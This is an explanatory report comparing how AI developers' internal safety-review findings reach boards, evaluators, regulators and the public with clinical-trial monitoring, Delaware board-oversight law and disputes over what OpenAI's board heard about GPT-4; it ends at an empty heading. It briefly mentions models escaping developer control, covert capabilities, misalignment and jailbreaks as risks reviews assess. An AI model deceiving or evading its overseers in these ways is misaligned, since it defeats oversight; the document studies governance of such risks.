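# Who outside an AI company learns what its internal safety reviews conclude

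## What do internal safety reviews conclude, and who counts as an outsider?

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An internal safety review is the developer's own process for judging how dangerous a model is and whether to train, use or release it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for such risks, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

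The public reads part of what an internal safety review concludes. Directors, trustees, hired evaluators and government offices read other parts at other times, and some of them have more power than the public to act on what they read.

### From a test score to a release

OpenAI, for example, has published the steps it follows to test its models for biological risk. Staff begin by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, so that the score reflects the model's ability rather than its safety training. They use the strongest settings and supporting software they have, as a determined attacker would, and their questions cover the stages of making a biological threat, from the idea to the release.

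Next, staff compare the results with a capability threshold, a predefined description of an ability that would meaningfully raise the risk. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 gave them. If the model seems to have crossed a threshold, staff write up the safeguards (trained refusals, monitoring of users, limits on who gets access) with evidence of how well they work. Then a committee advises on release and an executive decides.

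Each automated test has a score, fixed beforehand, that suggests a threshold is near, but the committee may weigh other evidence or ask for a deeper study. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, adds that the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule the possibility out. So "High" can mean either that the company demonstrated the ability or that it could not rule it out, and someone who hears only the label cannot tell which.

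The three leading Western developers give the work to different bodies:

- At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and may do so without the group; the board of directors can reverse the decision. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.
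- At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risks and draft a report. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then judge whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk.
- At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which lays out the review itself, the approving body is only "the appropriate governance function".

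In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of the research organisation GovAI complained that Google had not set out who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Naming the officers, as Anthropic does, does not solve a larger problem. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, another GovAI analysis from 2026, Williams and Freund say that Anthropic is grading its own homework, because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

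### Evidence, finding and decision

A company can pass on three separate things from a review. The evidence is what the reviewers looked at, such as scores, experiments, and records of how the safeguards performed. The finding is the conclusion they reached about the risk. The decision is what the company then did.

Suppose a developer finishes a model called Heron. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, Heron answers 68 of 100 questions correctly, above the warning level of 60 that the company had set. The review group considers the score, the quality of the test and the filters that block dangerous requests. It concludes that Heron could help a novice, but that the remaining risk is low with the filters on. A week later, the chief executive releases Heron to business customers only. The score is evidence, the group's conclusion is the finding, and the restricted release is the decision.

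Different people may learn each of these. An outside laboratory that ran the test knows the score but not what the company concluded from it. A director hears that the remaining risk is low but can't tell whether the test was any good. A customer sees that Heron is on sale. If the filters fail a month later, all of them will have known something about Heron's safety, but none will have known enough to raise a well-founded objection.

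An outside reviewer can see much the same evidence as a company and agree with only some of its conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version of an Anthropic assessment together with extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

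A safety review's finding does not by itself determine what a company does. Anthropic's policy allows it to go ahead even if it concludes that the AI industry is imposing a high level of risk, partly on the argument that its own models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must approve. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Outsiders therefore cannot infer from a model's release alone that the company judged the risk low.

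### System cards, Risk Reports and redaction

Much of what the public learns about a review comes from the system card, a document published with a model that describes the developer's tests and safeguards. For major deployments, OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each risk category and its reasons for deploying. Google publishes model cards, and it released a separate report with Gemini 3 on how the model compared with Google's thresholds.

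Companies publish system cards when they release models, so a company may use a model internally for months, perhaps its most capable one, without publishing a card for it. Anthropic's Risk Report partly addresses this gap. Every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the risks of its models in a new edition, which it writes in a private version and a redacted public one. The report covers all the company's public models, plus any internal model that Anthropic thinks could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) or from automated research. Anthropic must also judge the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

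The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case on misalignment from eight numbered claims, the first being that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A section on the limits of the argument follows. The report also discusses an unreleased model, called only "Model 2", which no system card tied to a release would have covered. It describes the situation as of July 15, up to a month before publication. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarked that such a lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

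Redaction means removing material from the version of a document that a wider audience sees. Anthropic lists four grounds for it in its policy (legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy) and adds that there may be others. Since July 2026, the policy has also required the company to disclose that each redaction exists and to aim to justify it briefly. Disclosure of this kind can give very little detail. In the contents list of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, one entry reads "Appendix redacted", between entries on protection levels and the security of model weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model).

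Access to Anthropic's Risk Reports has more levels than "private" and "public". At least 200 employees receive the complete text, and other staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal cuts. In a full external review, outside organisations receive a text from which Anthropic removes only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights. An outside reviewer may therefore read passages that an employee with regular clearance cannot.

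### Five questions about a channel

A channel is the rule or practice by which a finding reaches a recipient, and a recipient is anyone outside the review who is told the finding. Channels differ so much that the statement "the company shared its results" is almost uninformative. Five questions help distinguish one channel from another.

1. *What is sent?* It may be evidence, a finding, a decision or some mixture, and the yardstick matters as well. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is about harm to thousands of people, while its Frontier Governance Framework reaches down to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A reassuring conclusion under one need not be reassuring under the other.
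2. *When does it arrive?* Before the decision, a recipient can advise. Afterwards the same document is a notification. Anthropic's executives ordinarily share a Risk Report with the board and the Trust after they have approved it. In a clinical trial, by contrast, a data monitoring committee (independent experts who see the accumulating results) gives its advice while the trial can still be stopped.
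3. *Who chooses what to leave out?* Usually the company does. In a report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and also commercially sensitive text where the public benefit did not justify disclosure. The second ground requires someone to weigh the company's interest against the public's, and the company did the weighing. There can be a check on this. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic showed all the redacted text to METR and to an internal review team, and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate.
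4. *May the recipient publish?* A recipient bound to silence can still persuade the company in private, but cannot warn anyone else. There are positions in between. When METR published its review of the August report, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from it, and METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had used that power and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing.
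5. *Can the recipient act?* Acting might mean blocking a release, ordering a change, imposing a fine or replacing a director. Many recipients can do none of these. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, contains the warning that outside evaluation may not amount to much if its findings carry little weight in actual decisions.

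An outsider's access to information and its authority to act do not always go together. METR's review of the August report scores well on what METR was sent and fairly well on publication, but METR had no authority to stop anything. OpenAI's board can overturn a release decision, but its committee's access to the underlying material depends partly on what the committee asks for.

### Degrees of outside

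People outside the company differ widely in how much they depend on it for income, their position or information.

A company's directors may be outside the review, but they are hardly outsiders, since they owe the company legal duties and answer for its commercial success. Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are further removed because they have no financial stake in Anthropic, but what they know about a model still comes largely from Anthropic's briefings and reports.

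Evaluators paid by the company they evaluate are hard to classify as insiders or outsiders. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, although it says pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic also acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

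A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has a looser test for the external reviewers of Risk Reports. It rules out a team that owes *all* its income and standing to continued work with AI developers such as Anthropic. A consultancy with thousands of other clients would easily pass this test but would still have a financial reason to keep Anthropic as a client.

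A regulator does not need the company's business and may have legal power over it, but its access to information is limited. Google, for example, says it aims to tell the appropriate government authorities when a model reaches a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Google itself judges whether those conditions are met, so under this voluntary arrangement officials hear of a danger only if the internal review has already found one. Members of the public are freer still, because they have no contract to lose and no confidentiality to respect, but they can read only what is left after everyone else's redactions.

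## How do a clinical trial's monitoring findings reach regulators and ethics boards?

Like AI companies, drug companies assess the dangers of products they hope to sell, but medicine has older and more settled rules about who else learns the results. In a typical large trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a new drug or a comparison treatment, often a placebo. Patients and their doctors usually don't know who is getting which. If the drug is causing harm, someone needs to find out before the trial ends, which may require comparing the two groups without telling the people running the trial which patients are in which group.

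A data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, reviews a trial's results as it runs and advises the sponsor, the company or body that runs and pays for the trial. An outside advisory group proposed formal committees of this kind to the US National Heart Institute in 1967, because people close to a trial may not be objective about its early results. The sponsor may pass a finding to the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and to the investigators, the doctors who run the trial at each site. The finding may also reach the ethics boards that approve and oversee research on people. A trial has one monitoring committee but can have many ethics boards, each responsible for the patients at its own site.

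The FDA's 2006 guidance on how data monitoring committees should work was still in effect as of July 2026. The FDA still described its 2024 revision, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, as a draft. In FDA guidance, "should" means that the agency recommends something, and only the laws that the guidance cites are binding.

### What the committee sees

US law requires a monitoring committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. In other trials, the sponsor decides whether to have one, though the FDA strongly recommends it when participants are at risk of death or serious illness.

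The sponsor usually appoints and pays the members of a trial's data monitoring committee, who are mostly clinicians plus at least one statistician. Under the FDA's draft guidance, members should have no other continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and people known for strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable. A written charter sets the meeting schedule, the data the members will see and the recommendations they may make. The members should agree to the charter before anyone analyses interim results, and the FDA may ask to read it.

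Data monitoring committees often begin their meetings with an open session that the sponsor, investigators and FDA staff may attend, covering matters such as recruitment and dropout rates. In the closed session that follows, only committee members and the statistician who prepared the analysis see unblinded data, meaning results broken down by treatment group.

The FDA's 2006 guidance uses the example of a diabetes drug to show why a monitoring committee needs to see results by treatment group. Diabetics have more heart attacks than other people, so no single heart attack in the trial can be blamed on the drug. Suppose 3,000 patients enrol, half of them are given the drug, and 30 have heart attacks. The sponsor sees only the overall rate of 1%, which may be what it expected, while the committee can see that 21 of the 30 were taking the drug.

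Even so, the committee can't be sure that the drug caused the imbalance. If the drug had no effect on the heart, a split of 21 to 9 or worse, in either direction, would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A committee that compared 20 unrelated kinds of event, each with 30 cases, would have a better than even chance of finding at least one split that lopsided. The members therefore have to consider whether a harm is medically plausible and whether the drug is also saving lives. In its draft, the FDA asks sponsors to give the committee data on benefits as well as harms, and suggests that the committee should usually need less proof to stop a trial for harm than for success.

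### From the committee to the regulator

After the closed session, the committee sends the sponsor a recommendation. It usually recommends continuing the trial, and the FDA considers a one-sentence report sufficient in that case. The committee may instead propose a lower dose, a narrower group of patients, a new warning in the consent form, a pause or a complete stop. In those cases, it should explain its reasons clearly but include only the data the sponsor needs to decide.

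A trial's outside monitors hold the evidence, and the sponsor receives their finding with very little of it. This is the reverse of the usual arrangement at AI companies, where the company holds the evidence and outsiders receive an extract.

The sponsor still makes the decision, and may reject a recommendation to stop. What it may not do is sit on the safety information behind one. The binding rule is section 312.32 of the federal regulations on drugs, which the eCFR, the government's online code, publishes as *IND safety reporting*. (An IND, or investigational new drug application, is the filing under which a sponsor tests an unapproved drug on people.) A sponsor must report an event that meets three conditions:

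- It is serious, for example because it caused death, a stay in hospital or lasting disability.
- It is unexpected, meaning that the investigator's brochure, the document describing the drug's known risks, does not list it or lists it only in a milder or less specific form.
- There is evidence to suggest that the drug caused it.

For common events such as heart attacks, a higher rate in the group taking the drug than in the comparison group counts as evidence that the drug is a cause. The sponsor must send the report to the FDA and every participating investigator within 15 calendar days. If the reaction was unexpected and fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must notify the FDA within 7 calendar days.

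The 7-day deadline runs from when the sponsor first receives the information, but the 15-day deadline runs from when the sponsor determines that the information qualifies for reporting. A sponsor that is slow to decide therefore has more than 15 days in practice, although the rule also requires it to investigate all safety information promptly. The starting point also matters for the deadlines in laws on AI incidents.

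Under the FDA's draft guidance, a sponsor must investigate whether a recommendation from the monitoring committee needs to be reported. It must submit the finding and the supporting evidence only if it concludes that the drug may well be responsible. The sponsor has no such duty if the committee proposes a lower dose because of side effects that are unpleasant but not serious, though the FDA recommends passing on every safety recommendation. The law firm King & Spalding found in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) that the draft puts more emphasis on this link between committee and regulator than its predecessor did. The draft is not in effect, so for now the added emphasis is only a strong indication of what the FDA wants from sponsors.

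The committee may want stronger evidence before it recommends stopping a trial than the law requires before a sponsor must report a risk to the FDA. It can therefore recommend that a trial "continue as designed" even when the data show an imbalance that the FDA ought to know about. The FDA suggests that a separate safety team, or the committee itself if the sponsor gives it the job, review the combined data specifically to decide what to report.

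### From investigators to ethics boards

An ethics board usually gets its information third-hand. Investigators must promptly tell it about any "unanticipated problems" that put participants or others at risk. The board generally sees no results by treatment group, but unlike the monitoring committee, it can suspend or end its approval of the research at its own site. If it does so because of unexpected serious harm, it must give its reasons and report the action to the authorities, including the FDA if the trial involves an experimental drug or device.

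The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) added a more direct route in 1999. Under its *Guidance on Reporting Adverse Events to Institutional Review Boards*, each ethics board in an NIH-supported multi-site trial should receive a written summary after every monitoring board meeting. The monitoring board's secretary might send the summary to all the investigators, who must then pass it on to their ethics boards. It gives the date of the review, the harms recorded across all sites, without a breakdown by treatment group, and the monitoring board's conclusion about whether to change the trial.

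The FDA's 2006 guidance is less demanding, suggesting that sponsors may find it useful to tell ethics boards that a committee has met, even if the committee found nothing wrong. The main routes compare as follows.

| What is passed on | From and to | Basis | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to continue, change or stop | Committee to sponsor | FDA guidance and the charter | After each review |
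| Serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused | Sponsor to FDA and all investigators | Law | 15 days from the sponsor's determination |
| The same, if fatal or life-threatening | Sponsor to FDA | Law | 7 days from first receipt |
| Safety recommendation about events that are not serious | Sponsor to FDA | Draft guidance | None |
| Unanticipated problem involving risk | Investigator to ethics board | Law | "Promptly" |
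| Summary of the committee's review | Committee to investigators to ethics boards | NIH policy for multi-site trials it supports | After each review |
| Notice that the committee met and found no problem | Sponsor to ethics boards | 2006 guidance | None |

### Why the numbers stay secret

The interim results of a clinical trial are the best evidence about its patients' safety, but they are kept from the company, the doctors, the ethics boards and usually the regulator. Knowing them can spoil the trial. A doctor who learns that the drug is outperforming the placebo may become reluctant to enrol patients who might get the placebo. A company that learns this may be tempted to change the main outcome to whichever one looks best.

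Early results are also unreliable. Estimates vary widely when there are few cases, and each additional analysis raises the chance that an ineffective drug will appear to work. Committees therefore follow a statistical plan, written in advance, under which they may recommend stopping early for success only if the results are very strong.

A sponsor also benefits from not seeing its own trial's interim results. If a competitor publishes a trial showing that a different outcome matters more to patients, the sponsor can change its trial in response, and nobody can suspect it of acting on interim data. FDA staff generally stay blinded too, because they have to evaluate requests to change a trial. When a sponsor has seen interim data and wants to change the trial because of them, the FDA will typically ask to see the data as well.

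A recommendation can be shared because it reveals much less than the trial data do, but a sponsor told to "continue" can still infer that the drug has not yet shown an overwhelming benefit or obvious, severe harm.

Custom and contract largely keep the rest confidential. In its draft, the FDA suggests written confidentiality agreements between the sponsor and the committee members. Committees generally keep the minutes of closed sessions from everyone else, including the sponsor, until the trial is over. After that, the FDA may request the records and the data behind each interim analysis. Unlike the sponsor during a trial, an AI company that redacts its own risk report has read the whole document.

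### AstraZeneca's efficacy figure, March 2021

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had shown 79% efficacy against symptomatic disease in a large US trial. The announcement, *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2021), also reported 100% efficacy against severe disease and hospitalisation. The 79% figure was based on 141 cases of illness in an interim analysis of 32,449 participants, who were assigned two to one to vaccine or placebo.

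The trial's monitoring board thought the figure was out of date. Late that Monday, it told AstraZeneca and two federal bodies, according to Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*. The two bodies were the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH, and BARDA, which funds the development of vaccines and drugs for emergencies.

NIAID disclosed the matter that same night in what WKAR's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Data Questioned By Safety Board* (2021) called an unusual post-midnight statement. The agency warned that AstraZeneca may have used outdated information, which "may have provided an incomplete view of the efficacy data", and urged the company to review the data with the board. Gale (2021) reported for Bloomberg that the agency did not elaborate. The agency also gave no figure of its own.

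The board's efficacy estimate became public anyway, because *The New York Times* obtained its letter. ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) reports that the board put efficacy at 69–74%, and describes the letter as an accusation that the company deliberately misled the public. NIAID's earlier statement was much milder.

AstraZeneca replied within hours. HCPLive's *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim* (2021) reported that the 79% came from a planned interim analysis with a data cut-off of 17 February. The company added that a preliminary look at the fuller "primary" analysis gave consistent results. Both sides could be right about the facts, because the interim analysis was planned and its data were 33 days old on the day of the announcement.

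The company published the primary analysis on 25 March. AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III primary analysis confirms safety and efficacy* (2021) reported an efficacy of 76%, and still 100% against severe disease. It also stated that the company had presented the results to the monitoring board. The new analysis covered 190 cases, 49 more than the previous one, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *AstraZeneca Releases US Phase III Primary Analysis of COVID-19 Vaccine*.

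A rough calculation shows why those 49 cases mattered. Twice as many people received the vaccine as the placebo, so 79% efficacy with 141 cases implies about 42 cases in the vaccine group and 99 in the placebo group. With 76% efficacy and 190 cases, the numbers are about 62 and 128. Roughly 20 of the 49 new cases were therefore in the vaccine group, and those later cases alone would imply an efficacy of only about 65%. An estimate from so few cases is very noisy, but it suggests why someone looking at recent data would have worried about the headline figure.

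Opinions differ on whether the board behaved well. The University of Oxford (2021), which developed the vaccine with AstraZeneca, presented the new result as consistent with the old one. The treatment-information group i-Base criticised the board in *US phase 3 results enable FDA review of the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine*, calling its intervention "highly unusual", complaining that it had undermined confidence in the vaccine, and asking the board to explain how its estimate had been so wrong. The last criticism seems harsh, because the final 76% was two points above the top of the board's range and three points below AstraZeneca's first announcement, so neither side had been far off. The damage to public confidence is a more serious objection, because the public first heard a warning with no figures and then saw a leaked number without the analysis behind it.

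In an ordinary industry trial, the board writes to the sponsor, and the sponsor decides who else needs to know. In this case, government agencies received the warning alongside the company, and one of them, NIAID, published it, though the board itself published nothing. NIAID also had a reputation to protect, since the NIH had issued its own press release on the Monday, headed "Investigational AstraZeneca vaccine prevents COVID-19".

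The three-day turnaround is not a good guide to the usual pace. The board was objecting to a claim that AstraZeneca had already made in public, and the company was already preparing to send the primary analysis to the FDA within weeks. A board worried about an unpublished side effect would have had no press release to correct and would have depended on the ordinary route through the sponsor.

### When the regulator gets too many reports

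The ordinary route has a different weakness. Sponsors send the FDA so many urgent safety reports that the important ones are hard to find.

In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), Jarow and colleagues at the FDA examined reports to the agency's cancer and blood-disease office. The office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year from 2006 to 2014, or about 70 every working day. The team reviewed a random sample of 160 reports from 2015 and judged only 22 (14%) informative.

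The most common fault, found in 54% of the reports, was that they described events the drug's documents already listed, according to Mezher (2016) in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*. Only 38 of the 160 reports met all three legal criteria. Of those, 16 concerned events that the researchers had anticipated in the patients under study, leaving 22.

A sample of 160 has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the informative share was almost certainly below a quarter. The result may not hold for other parts of the FDA, because cancer patients suffer many serious events whatever drug they take. But if the 2015 share also applied in earlier years, this office alone received about 15,000 uninformative urgent reports a year.

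In 2010, the FDA tried to reduce the number of safety reports by tightening its definitions and telling sponsors to assess common events in aggregate instead of reporting each case individually. Jarow and colleagues found that the number of reports per drug application rose slightly afterwards. They attributed this to differences between countries' rules, fear of legal liability, and uncertainty about when a pattern in the combined data becomes reportable. Jarow complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*.

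Sponsors have reason to over-report. A company that fails to report a real danger may face lawsuits, while a needless report does it little harm and takes the FDA some time to read. Any rule that penalizes missed reports but not needless ones is likely to encourage over-reporting, including a rule for AI companies.

The FDA tried again in December 2025, issuing final guidance for sponsors and a separate document for investigators. The RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025), a summary from a professional body for research quality, describes reducing over-reporting as an aim of the sponsor guidance. The FDA (2025) also revised its advice on aggregate analysis so that sponsors would need to unblind data less often to assess safety. Nobody has yet repeated the 2015 audit to see whether the new advice works.

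### What ethics boards can do with what they receive

Ethics boards have complained about the same excess of reports for longer, and have fewer staff to handle it. The NIH introduced its summaries in 1999 partly because boards were getting reports of individual events from other hospitals, sometimes twice and months apart. The reports had no numerators or denominators, so a board might learn that a patient in another city had suffered liver failure, but not how many others had, or how many people were taking the drug. In a letter to researchers about the new policy, the NIH acknowledged that boards found the format and content of such reports "often less than helpful".

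Reports to ethics boards can also be inaccurate. Relias Media's *Study finds adverse reports inaccurate in cancer trials* describes research on serious-event reports sent to one ethics board from trials of a cancer drug. The researchers compared the reports with the patients' original medical records and found that they were too often incomplete or wrong, which they warned could delay the discovery of safety problems.

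The committee's summary should be better than individual reports, since it covers harms from all the sites and comes from people who have compared the treatment groups. There is some evidence that recipients want it. An earlier FDA draft, *Guidance for Clinical Investigators, Sponsors, and IRBs*, lists monitoring committee reports, including those that found no problem, among the kinds of information described as useful at a public hearing. But there is little evidence that the summaries reliably arrive or that boards make better decisions with them. The complaints and the comparison with medical records both concern individual reports. The NIH policy dates from 1999 and covers only trials that the NIH supports.

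Even when a summary arrives on time, an ethics board that reads "continue as designed" cannot check that conclusion, because the monitoring committee does not share its comparison between groups. The board has to rely on the committee's competence and independence, which is why the FDA's draft encourages boards overseeing risky trials to ask at the outset whether a committee exists and who sits on it.

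The December 2025 guidance may have increased the already large number of safety reports that ethics boards receive, though it was meant to reduce the number sent to the FDA. The NIH's ethics board office used to tell investigators to forward a safety report only if it revealed an unanticipated problem for their particular study or might make participants reconsider taking part, because many reports from drug companies did neither. The FDA now considers every properly qualifying safety report an unanticipated problem, so the NIH's *Guidance on submitting IND safety reports to the IRB* tells investigators to forward all of them.

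WCG, a company that runs a large commercial ethics board, changed its procedures in April 2026. In *How Should Sponsors, Investigators, and IRBs Navigate the FDA's Updated IND Safety*, WCG asks for all such reports within five calendar days and says an expert generally reviews each one within a week. WCG then reports the problem to the FDA, unless it has documented evidence that the FDA already knows. A report that a sponsor sent to both the FDA and the investigators can therefore reach the FDA again through the ethics board.

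## What do company boards learn?

The executives who act on safety findings at OpenAI and Anthropic are also responsible for sales and for keeping up with rivals. In an ordinary company, only the board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, so the board is the obvious group to tell about a finding that management might want to play down.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified to a jury in May 2026 as a paid expert witness for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer said that a nonprofit's board oversees the people who run the organisation, rather than running it itself, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of this. Directors can hardly judge how a chief executive handles danger if they don't know what dangers the staff have found.

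### What the law requires of directors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Since a 1996 case about a healthcare company called Caremark, the state's courts have expected directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious risks and violations of the law. Directors also have a duty not to knowingly ignore the system's warnings. If they fail in either duty, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf.

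A leading example is a shareholder's lawsuit over the board of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell's products made many people ill and killed three, and the company recalled all its products, according to Atkins and Lockwood (2019), in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*. The shareholder alleged that the board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received alarming test results, but the board's minutes contained no sign that the directors heard about them. A lower court dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived it in June 2019.

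Blue Bell's managers had food-safety procedures and government inspectors visited its plants, but the court did not think this excused the board. According to a law firm's summary, *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019), directors who leave compliance entirely to management may breach their duty. The duty is strongest for risks the court called "mission critical", which plainly include food safety at a company that sells only ice cream.

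But the duty is easy to satisfy. The 2019 ruling let the lawsuit go ahead and did not find the directors liable. Wachtell Lipton's *The Delaware Supreme Court Refines the Rules of Risk Management* (2019) says directors are traditionally liable only for an "utter failure" to attempt a reasonable reporting system. The plaintiff must also show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019), a post on a blog for deal lawyers. Even after the Blue Bell case, Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeated an old description of such claims as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

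If the developer of Heron, the imaginary model that scored above its warning level, had no arrangement for telling directors about safety tests, its directors would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's board. A one-page summary every quarter might well be enough to protect them, even if it left out the score. The duty sets no deadline for telling the board about a finding and does not require directors to look at the evidence, delay a model or inform anyone outside. Shareholders enforce it after the harm has happened, by suing over the company's losses rather than the public's.

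It also applies less clearly to a conglomerate. For a company that sells little except AI models, a catastrophe caused by one of them looks "mission critical". A shareholder of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind and earns most of its money from advertising, would find that harder to argue. Google's framework also doesn't make clear whether Alphabet's directors learn of a finding, because the "appropriate governance function" that approves a review could be a board committee or a group of managers. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, provides for executives to share each Risk Report with the company's board.

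### What OpenAI's directors heard about GPT-4

OpenAI's board did receive information about safety in 2022 and 2023. The dispute is over whether it was accurate and complete.

At the time, a nonprofit's board controlled all of OpenAI. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint safety committee that reviewed new models before release. Keach Hagey, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, later used insiders' accounts to reconstruct what the directors knew. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked at Georgetown University, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

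Microsoft also began testing GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors about the breach. *OpenAI #12*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists this among the main facts of Hagey's article, along with a dispute about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Altman had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the joint committee's review. The company's top lawyer denied saying this. Mowshowitz thought skipping the review was "not crazy" in itself, but that misreporting the lawyer's advice was unacceptable.

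The board therefore received a wrong finding about the enhancements. It received nothing about the Indian test, although the company had broken its own procedure. Directors can't easily detect either kind of error, because a false report of a committee's approval looks just like a true one.

Toner has said this was part of a pattern. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked. She also said nobody had told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying. The Daily Journal reports that she repeated the claim under oath in a video deposition shown to the jury in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, and added that she was used to the board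 not being informed about things. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified at the same trial that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman said.

Nathan Labenz tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI as a red-teamer, a person who tries to make a model misbehave. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he described being in contact with the board during that work and noticing that it did not know about GPT-4's jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and had not tried the model before its early release. This is one tester's account, but if it is right, the directors could have learned a good deal by using the model for an afternoon.

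### The company's answer

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the previous one dismissed Altman in November 2023, replied to Toner and McCauley in *The Economist* in May 2024. They relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which drew on dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents, according to The Decoder. The review concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. The new directors also said that they had been in almost daily contact with the company for six months and had found Altman forthcoming (Reuters, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, 2024).

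They answered that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, to learn how useful its models were in conversation. Business Insider reports that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. When Altman was asked at the 2026 trial whether he had misled people in business, he answered "I do not think so", according to DW. The jury found for OpenAI and Altman, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. But Musk had claimed that they abandoned a charity's mission in order to enrich insiders, and the verdict does not establish what directors heard about GPT-4.

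The reply about ChatGPT is fair as regards danger, since adding a chat window to a model that developers had been using for months probably did not make a catastrophe much more likely. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that directors learned of a major launch from social media, and it is irrelevant to the complaints about GPT-4, which concern the safety review itself.

Even if WilmerHale is right that no dangerous product prompted the dismissal, the directors could still have heard false statements about safety approvals. Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, agrees that the reason was dishonesty rather than a disagreement about AI risk. OpenAI has not published the full results of the review, as Toner complained, so outsiders can't see what the lawyers concluded about the approvals or the Indian test.

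### The Safety and Security Committee

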